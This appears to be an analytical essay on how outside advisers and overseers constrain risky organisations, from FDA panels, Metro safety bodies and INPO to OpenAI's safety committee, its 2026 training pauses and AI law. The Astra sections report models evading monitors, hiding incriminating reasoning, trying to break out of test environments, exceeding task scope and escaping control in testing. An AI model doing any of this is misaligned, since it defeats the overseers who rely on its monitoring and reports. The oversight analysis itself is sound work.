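If an objection hurts the company as much as an endorsement helps it, the company will consult the panel whenever it thinks an objection is less likely than not. If publicity makes the harm from an objection four times as large, the company will consult the panel only when the chance of an objection is below 20%. The panel would then mostly see the proposals that least need its review. Publicity also makes an endorsement more valuable, which gives the company more reason to consult, so the result depends on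 whether the harm from an objection or the value of an endorsement increases more proportionally.

The FDA's behaviour fits this account in one respect, since Daval and colleagues found that it rarely went back to a committee before approving a drug the committee had opposed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets this as a way to protect the agency's reputation and avoid scrutiny. The counts alone can't establish a motive. In the eight cases where a committee voted twice on the same drug, the second vote was always favourable and the FDA approved the drug, so officials may have asked again mainly when they expected support.

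Keeping advice secret would remove the company's reason to avoid the panel, but it would also bring back the conditions of 1956. The alternative is to make consultation mandatory, as Congress did for new reactors. AI developers still decide for themselves whether to consult advisers, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not publish its decisions. A developer could promise to consult its advisers and to publish their verdict when it acts, leaving out sensitive details. But a chief executive can quickly break a voluntary promise, and Axon's board had no way to hold back the school drones until it had reviewed them.

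## Power to delay or stop

Axon's ethics board could only urge the company not to announce its school drones. Stop power is the formal authority to delay or forbid an activity, and an adviser who has it doesn't have to persuade anyone first. Washington's Metro had an overseer without that power and later had one with it.

### Two overseers of the Washington Metro

The Metro serves the District of Columbia and parts of Maryland and Virginia. From 1997 the three governments oversaw its safety through the Tri-State Oversight Committee, with two members from each. The committee could review the Metro's safety plans and ask for repairs, but it couldn't order them, impose fines or take trains out of service.

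On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train hit the back of another near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stationary train, so the automatic controls let the train behind it keep going. Metro's engineers had developed a test for such faults after a similar failure in 2005, but Metro never used it routinely across the network. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the ineffective oversight and lack of authority of the Tri-State Oversight Committee, which monitored Metro's safety, among the contributing causes. Later in 2009, Metro's managers barred the committee's monitors from tracks where trains were running, and let them on only after The Washington Post reported the dispute.

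In 2012 Congress required states to give their rail overseers enforcement powers and make them independent of the systems they oversaw. Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia had not yet replaced the committee that oversaw Washington's Metro when, on 12 January 2015, an electrical fault filled a tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza station with smoke. One passenger on a stranded train died, and about 90 people were injured. The Federal Transit Administration took over Metro's safety oversight that October and handed it to a new body, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, in March 2019. The commission can order repairs, fine Metro, remove vehicles from service and suspend trains on a line.

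The commission used its strongest powers two and a half years later. On 12 October 2021 a Blue Line train derailed near Arlington Cemetery station because the wheels on one axle had moved too far apart. Nobody died, and Metro kept running cars of the same type, its newest, the 7000 series, while investigators worked. On 17 October the commission ordered all 748 of them, about 60% of the fleet, out of service from the next morning. Metro began to bring some back in December, but the commission stopped Metro again on 29 December after finding that it had run cars despite wheel measurements that should have kept them out of service. The cars started to return the following June.

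### What the Metro case can show

The October order clearly changed a decision, because Metro was running the trains on Sunday and had to stop on Monday. The old committee could only have recommended stopping them. The December order shows that the commission could also check whether Metro was keeping to the agreed plan and act the same day if it wasn't.

It is much harder to tell whether the commission made Metro safer overall, because Metro also changed its management, carried out a large track repair programme in 2016 and 2017, and replaced its oldest cars. Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether safety improved. In Metro's first 43 years, three train accidents killed passengers. At that rate, there would be about a 60% chance of going seven years without one even if nothing had improved.

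The commission's power to order a stop also did not help it discover the fault. Metro and the manufacturer had known since 2017 that wheels on some of these cars could shift, but the commission learned this only after the derailment. The commission could have acted two years earlier if Metro had told it.

The order also made passengers wait much longer for crowded trains. Some of them presumably drove instead, which is more dangerous per mile than taking a train. Few people would blame a rail commission for a death on the road, so the commission has little reason to consider that risk. A body with the power to stop an activity can therefore be too cautious as well as too lenient.

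### The joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft

Before OpenAI had its present committee, it ran a Deployment Safety Board jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board was supposed to approve major new models before either company released them, but it could only review models that were submitted to it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, without the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. By Kokotajlo's account, the board did nothing to prevent a wider release even after learning of the test. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for proof, she found that the board had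 approved only one.

A related claim came up in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news outlet, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but his answer doesn't establish that the conduct took place. The evidence about the Indian test is stronger because Microsoft eventually confirmed it, despite having good reason to deny it.

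The jury also saw recorded testimony from Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Directors who doubt what their CEO tells them may have all the formal power they need and still not know when to use it, as happened to the Metro commission with the wheels.

### How OpenAI's committee gained its independence

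OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal and return. Four directors sat on it, including Altman. According to OpenAI (2024), so did five of the company's technical leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company they were to assess. The committee could only make recommendations for the full board to consider.

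The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. One result, announced that September in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), was that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

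Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release. The committee, "along with the full board", would have the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. That wording left unclear whether the four members could delay a model alone or needed the other directors to agree.

After its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI had two boards, one for the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that develops and sells the models. The safety committee was placed under the Foundation's board, which put it formally outside the business it oversees, although most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

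### What the attorneys general secured

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. Rob Bonta of California negotiated a memorandum of understanding, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection that set out OpenAI's commitments. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two documents. Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

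The table lists the terms that bear most directly on the committee.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop power | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026 |
| Grounds for decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission | No public account of how directors apply the rule |
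| Kolter's access | Kolter may attend all the company's board meetings as an observer and see what its board receives on safety | No reported dispute |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board | Met in September 2026 |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No staff publicly known to work on oversight |
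| Reporting | The company publishes a yearly report on progress towards its mission | First report due, none publicly known |

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Their main effect was therefore to make those powers more secure. A board can change a committee's remit at its next meeting, but OpenAI would now have to explain the change to two attorneys general.

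The rule on grounds for decisions may matter as much as the power to halt a release. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes serious harm if OpenAI releases it now, *L* the cost of that harm and *c* the cost of waiting until it is safe. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p* > *c* / *L*

Suppose waiting costs $50 million and the harm would come to $10 billion. A director who counts all the harm would wait if the chance of harm, *p*, were above 0.5%. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, a director who counts only the company's losses would wait only if *p* were above 5%. Between 0.5% and 5%, a committee that counts all the harm would stop a release that the company would choose to make. A committee with the same legal power that counted only the company's losses would have no reason to overrule the company.

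The calculation leaves out what the public loses while it waits for a useful model. Including that loss would raise the 0.5% threshold. The calculation also assumes that someone can estimate *p*, which is the hardest part of the committee's work.

### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, when he had to answer at the Musk trial, he said, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," according to Not For Private Gain. He added that the committee's questions had caused many smaller delays, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

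Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that any safety adviser at an AI developer has delayed a model, and he would have known about every case. At the trial, OpenAI wanted to show that the non-profit still had control, but a false claim about two specific requests would have been risky because other witnesses could have contradicted it.

Even so, two successes are too few to predict from them how OpenAI would respond to a costly request. A company that agreed to only half of all requests would still agree to two in a row a quarter of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed or for how long.

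The lack of resistance may mean that managers accept the committee's authority, that the committee asks only for delays they can easily accommodate, or that managers give way because the committee could compel them. In the last case, this power affects their decisions even though the committee never formally uses it, and Kolter's word "requested" may understate that effect.

The many smaller delays probably reveal more about the committee's everyday influence. A part-time director who isn't sure that a model is dangerous may hesitate to halt it, but can easily ask for another test. Such requests carry more weight when everyone knows the director can block the release.

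### Astra and the training pauses of 2026

The committee faced much harder questions the summer after Kolter's testimony. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it decided that its new model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and added that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

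According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pause development once a model reached the Critical level, and the company had never before paused development over safety. Such a rule can do some of an adviser's work by setting in advance what should trigger a stop. But the framework did not specify what safeguards the model would need before work could resume. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI improvised them, and that the company's newer Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, omits the commitment to stop.

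OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after first suspecting that the model had reached the threshold. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company delayed the release by an unspecified time to add safeguards and submitted the model to the US government for a voluntary review.

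The decision to release Astra was difficult. In OpenAI's tests, Astra respected security restrictions far more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, where models could try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a task, Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Good test results are weaker evidence that a model behaves well if the model has become better at hiding bad behaviour.

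Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk, OpenAI's leaders decide, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, so the committee should have had a part in clearing Astra. OpenAI did not mention the committee in the August announcement, in *Path to Astra*, or in the safety overview. The committee may have demanded the pause, approved a plan that managers brought to it, or asked for more and failed to get it. OpenAI did say that the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

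Two more stops followed in September. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 28 September the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not kept within the scope of its tasks. The committee's part in both decisions is again unknown.

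Toner, who had by then left OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. She argued a pause should last until the company meets a safety standard, not for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended. A committee with the power to stop work could help with both problems by refusing to let work resume until it had seen the evidence, whatever competitors were doing.

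### Stopping a test within 30 minutes

The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but that power could not have stopped the internal test behind the Hugging Face incident. The attorneys general's terms also let it oversee how OpenAI develops models, and Not For Private Gain describes an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines those terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could order a halt to a training run.

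Directors who meet only occasionally could not supervise such tests. OpenAI has given that job to its staff. On 27 June, the staff on call let the test continue, but OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

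The new rule shifts the burden of proof from showing that the test is dangerous to showing that it is safe. This makes it easier for a junior engineer to stop valuable work, because the engineer is following a procedure rather than challenging a manager. It also causes unnecessary pauses. If one serious alarm in ten is real and staff can clear half of the false ones in time, every 100 alarms will lead to 55 pauses, 45 of them unnecessary. Managers may eventually want to relax the rule for this reason, and the committee could usefully insist that they get its consent first.

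The committee could also act at the start of a training run. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning. If the committee had to approve those documents, it would have a say several months before it reviews a finished model.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

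On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and was briefly one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where the Foundation says he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

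Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk that people permanently lose control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, an unusually bleak view for a new director. He warns that these are rough personal estimates. Together they imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years.

Christiano argues that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, so progress could accelerate very quickly. He also argues that companies train their models to get as much reward as they can, which may teach some models to deceive people or seek power. He believes fast progress would leave less time to correct this and make any failure worse.

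He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". He describes the move as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and wants outsiders to judge all developers by verifiable behaviour and results. His own committee's decisions are confidential, so they give outsiders very little to judge.

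Christiano's seat appears to satisfy the requirement for another director who serves only the non-profit. The Foundation's announcement describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, and Kolter has a similar position. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* instead reports that Christiano was joining both boards, which would not have met the requirement. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that is otherwise highly critical of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement about seven weeks before the deadline.

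The appointment gives the committee a member who can question OpenAI's researchers on technical details and who has publicly said that the danger is urgent. It would be awkward for OpenAI if he resigned in protest. But he has only one vote, and he joined too late to take part in clearing Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet the bar less than three weeks after he joined, though nothing public connects him with that decision.

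### Staff, overlapping boards and secrecy

Critics mostly accept that the committee has strong formal powers but doubt that it can use them. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy organisation, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to work on its grants. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive either.

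A committee with part-time members is not necessarily weak. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also consists of part-time experts, but it has permanent staff who prepare its reviews. OpenAI's directors have other demanding jobs. Kolter runs a university department, and Christiano works for the government. They have no staff of their own, so they depend on the company's managers for test results and explanations. Transluce's unredacted findings will give them one other source, but only for the few models in that assessment.

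The overlap between the boards is the most obvious structural weakness. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the committee's membership has otherwise stayed the same since 2025, three of its five members do too. Directors on both boards have to consider investors' interests in most of their work for the company but set them aside on safety questions. Somebody must also decide which questions count as safety questions. For example, a new model design that cuts costs but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow could be presented to the directors as either a commercial or a safety choice, and different rules apply to each.

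Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* states that D'Angelo, a member of the committee since its creation, holds shares in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion contract to supply OpenAI. Some of the people overseeing OpenAI's models could therefore lose money if those models were delayed for a long time, though none of this shows that a director has put private interests first.

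Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation has a financial stake in the company it oversees. The stake is worth close to $200 billion, which the Foundation plans to spend on charitable work. Even a director who cares only about the mission might hesitate to halt a model if doing so would cut the stake's value by a tenth, because $20 billion could pay for a great deal of medical research.

Secrecy makes all these criticisms hard to test. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the board resolution setting out the committee's authority, the contractual meaning of "safety and security", and an account of when the committee has required safeguards or delayed a model. Some details of a dangerous model should stay confidential, but publishing the yearly number of reviews, objections and delays would reveal no trade secrets, and Kolter has already disclosed part of that count in open court.

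OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could have supplied these figures. It was due about a year after the restructuring took effect in late October 2025, but by early December 2026 OpenAI was not publicly known to have published it.

It is also unclear how much the committee hears about failures. Bonta, who had negotiated the memorandum, sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Xinhua's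 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If the committee knew only about the public incidents, it knew about roughly a third of the total.

### Would more checks make AI developers safer?

If one committee might miss a danger, adding reviewers is an obvious remedy. David Robinson argued for more checks in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic. The political scientist Scott Sagan had given reasons for caution in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure.

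The case for more checks is easy to state in numbers. If each reviewer misses a given danger with probability *m*, and the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is

chance that everyone misses it = *m*^*n*

If *m* is 30% and reviewers err independently, one reviewer misses the danger 30% of the time, two both miss it 9% of the time, and all three miss it less than 3% of the time when there are three. Adding reviewers may be more cost-effective than most other safety measures.

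Sagan objects that reviewers affect one another. People who share a task tend to do less of it because each expects the others to catch mistakes. QinetiQ supported the Nimrod safety case without reading the underlying reports, which suggests how this can happen. But the effect would have to be large to make a second reviewer worthless. In the example, each reviewer would have to miss 55% of dangers instead of 30% before the pair did no better than one careful reviewer.

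Reviewers' reliance on the same information is a more serious problem. Suppose a company's test results hide 10% of dangers from every reviewer who relies on them. Three reviewers would then miss about 12% of dangers, rather than 3%, and even a hundred would miss at least 10%. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its leaders and its Safety and Security Committee probably all start from much the same test results. A fourth body that read the same documents would add little, but an assessor who could run separate tests might find dangers the others had missed.

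Extra protection can also encourage people to take more risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers took some comfort from a backup seal in its booster rockets, but the cold on the morning of the launch affected both seals. At an AI developer, a manager might approve a riskier test or submit a doubtful model, assuming that the monitors or the committee would catch any problem. In the example with two unrelated reviewers, managers would have to take more than three times as many risks to cancel the benefit, but fewer if the reviewers also shared bad information.

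In the nuclear case, Sagan also worried that each additional guard might help a thief. If one guard in a thousand is corrupt, a force of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including at least one corrupt guard. AI companies make a similar argument about leaks when they restrict outside assessors' access, but it is a weak reason to withhold information from a committee of only five directors.

Sagan's argument is therefore stronger against adding reviewers who duplicate one another than against checks in general. Before the Fort Totten collision, Metro had its own managers, a board of directors and the tri-state committee, and the National Transportation Safety Board found fault with all of them. A fourth group without access to the track or power over the trains would probably have failed too.

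The power to stop a release can also cause the complacency Sagan describes, because managers may take the committee's silence as proof that a model is safe. OpenAI could guard against this by requiring the committee to approve each major release in writing and to list the evidence it examined and the questions it could not settle. Managers could then not treat a lack of objections as approval, and members would have to put their names to decisions they might otherwise have let pass.

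## Regulators, insurers and laws that back the advisers

An adviser who cannot stop an activity may still be hard to ignore if someone else will punish the organisation for rejecting the advice. A regulator can withhold a licence and an insurer can raise premiums, so the adviser mainly has to make sure they hear about the problem. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has relied on such backing for more than four decades. It is a private body whose members include every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

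### Why the utilities agreed to inspect one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to Devanney, a blogger critical of nuclear regulation, operators at Davis-Besse in Ohio had faced essentially the same failure 18 months earlier and prevented any damage, but nobody had passed the lesson on. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded INPO that December.

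They had a financial reason to care about one another's plants. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, every operator must contribute if an accident at any US plant causes more damage than that plant's own liability insurance covers. The charge can now exceed $150 million per reactor. If *d* is the charge and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the yearly chances of such an accident at each reactor, then

expected yearly bill per reactor = *d* × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

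Suppose 99 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident and one badly run reactor has a 1 in 100 chance. That one reactor accounts for about half of every operator's expected bill. The other operators would gain more by bringing that reactor up to standard than by making any of their own safer.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's study of the nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident, says the utilities united "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". Officials told Rees that each company had behaved like an island before the accident.

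### How INPO evaluates a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. Its 2011 report describes the process at a time when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites:

1. INPO assembles a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers from other plants who join for this evaluation only. None of those peers may work for the utility under review.
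2. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. It examines operations, maintenance and training, and watches control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies.
3. The team writes its report and INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The plant replies with the steps it will take on each problem.
4. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1.
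5. The insurer looks at the grades and charges highly rated plants lower premiums.
6. INPO notifies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if it has found serious problems at a particular plant.

Only seven to ten of the 66 sites (10% to 15%) had a grade of 3 or 4, so an executive with a poor grade stood out. The oil spill commission quotes one chief executive as saying that the industry's entire leadership then concentrates on the poor performer.

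The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual company owned by the utilities. The rating agency AM Best said it "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage" in the country, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, so losing this cover could endanger a plant's licence as well as its owner's finances.

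INPO describes its current methods in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It now alternates full reviews with smaller visits whose size depends on how well the plant is performing. If a utility does not respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive approaches the utility's chief executive, then its board of directors, and can finally suspend the utility's membership. INPO also makes sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that the utility has failed to report. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar last resort for AI assessors.

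### The Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO had all of these connections in the mid-1980s, but for more than two years they weren't enough to fix Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

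INPO's evaluators reported declining performance in December 1984. A year later they found standards "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5. Philadelphia Electric drew up improvement programmes, and the plant's grade improved to 4 in the next evaluation, in late 1986. Pate described the managers as defensive throughout.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21*. Pate's letter attributes the tip to engineers from General Electric. The utility had hired six of them to get the operators to behave more professionally, and they went to the NRC after complaints to managers had achieved nothing.

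The oil spill commission's report says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown order, but Pate's letter and the NRC's notice both point to the reports of sleeping operators. The commission also says that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown. That evidently wasn't the case in 1986, because Peach Bottom kept running for almost 15 months after INPO told the plant's managers about its 5. In 1984, the company had agreed to its insurer's request to see INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover, but Pate's chronology of 31 events includes no action by the insurer.

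INPO's position became much stronger once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The next month the company's managers still told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant, but the NRC did not accept this. INPO's autumn evaluation gave the plant another 5.

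In December the company refused to show INPO its interviews with plant staff. It gave way after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. Staff had reported that everyone in the control room was once asleep, and that operators played video games and had rubber-band fights on duty.

In his January letter, Pate blamed senior managers. The company had removed operators and supervisors, but none of the senior managers appeared to have lost a job. INPO asked the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners, every director and the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". That was largely true, because INPO had already made most of the criticisms in private, but now people with power over the company would read them.

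Austin resigned on 3 February, five days after forwarding the letter, according to TMIA (2019), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. Several other top executives eventually lost their jobs. INPO's letter probably hastened these departures, but the NRC had already rejected the managers' account of the problem, so the executives might have had to leave anyway. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, then the largest fine in its history, as Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported. The plant stayed shut until 1989, and two years without its electricity presumably cost the company far more than the fine.

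Pate did not think more overseers would solve the problem. The company's recovery plan had added quality inspectors, outside experts, review boards, and further groups to check whether these were effective. Pate warned that so many checks would undermine the managers who were supposed to be accountable for the plant. Sagan makes a similar point about redundant safeguards.

### Conditions that other industries lack

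Peer pressure worked better in nuclear power than in the chemical industry, which started its own programme, Responsible Care, after a 1984 gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Andrew King found that the programme had not improved its members' performance, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. It did help them financially, because an accident at one company did less damage to the others' share prices after the programme began. The oil spill commission viewed the programme more favourably, citing research that credited its success to executives pressing their counterparts at industry meetings.

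King's finding fits the broader conclusion of *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective self-regulation needs, above all, a direct way to punish companies that don't comply. INPO can call on the insurer and the NRC for that. An ineffective programme may do harm, because regulators and the public may trust it more than it deserves.

The oil spill commission recommended a safety institute for offshore drilling but doubted that the industry could copy INPO exactly. Nuclear plants are few, stay in one place and use a small number of designs. Oil companies use more varied technology. They worried about showing it to competitors and feared that agreeing on safety measures might break antitrust law.

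AI developers would have the same difficulties. An AI version of INPO would send Google engineers to examine OpenAI's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Independent groups such as METR avoid that problem, but they cannot make the other chief executives put pressure on a company with a poor result. And no law makes Anthropic pay for damage that OpenAI's models cause.

### Secret grades and an industry that judges itself

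INPO's board consists mainly of the chief executives of the utilities it evaluates, and their companies pay for its work. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether this is a conflict of interest and has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. Devanney considers INPO far more effective than the NRC, but says that the large utilities control INPO and have little reason to welcome new competitors.

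INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so the public cannot check these criticisms against them. *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, an article in Energy Daily, reported that the campaign group Public Citizen had compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. The group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO had raised in all eight areas covered. If the group is right, a regulator that backs safety advisers helps only when it acts on what it learns.

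Confidentiality also reduced what the NRC published. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a 1991 audit for Congress, found that about 12 times in two years the NRC had not issued a public notice about a potential safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. People living near the plants did not receive those warnings.

CaseBriefsCo's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* describes how Public Citizen's nuclear project sued for access to reports that INPO had given the NRC in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC, holding that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally make public.

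INPO says staff speak frankly to its evaluators because they trust that the information will stay private. Engineers and operators at Peach Bottom described embarrassing behaviour in interviews that were not meant for publication, which gives this argument some support. But privacy also let the managers there reject INPO's findings for two years without having to defend themselves to anyone outside. INPO could keep its interviews confidential and still publish each plant's grade, although managers might then put more effort into disputing grades than into fixing problems.

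The industry's record has improved since 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns and lower radiation doses for workers. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from INPO. INPO's evaluations failed to prevent the corrosion that workers discovered in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid in 2002. The following year, INPO began special visits to look for the kind of leak that had caused it.

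### The law behind AI advisers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the company to hire any. Only the state attorney general can sue over a breach. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

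An assessor's finding has no automatic effect under SB 53. A company may legally reject the finding if doing so is consistent with its framework and doesn't mislead the public. But a finding that the company ignored its own framework could become evidence in a lawsuit. Attorney General Rob Bonta has already alleged, in his suit over the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI broke its internal policies, so a court may have to decide how far such policies bind a developer.

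European law gives outside evaluators a firmer role. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, as Charnock and colleagues note. The code allows exceptions when a model is similar to one already judged safe, or when a company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

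Signatories also have to include any available reports from these evaluators, favourable or not, in the safety report they send to the Commission's AI Office, subject to confidentiality. The Act's scientific panel has a more direct power. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert without asking the developer. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it may investigate, and can ultimately restrict the model or order the company to withdraw it.

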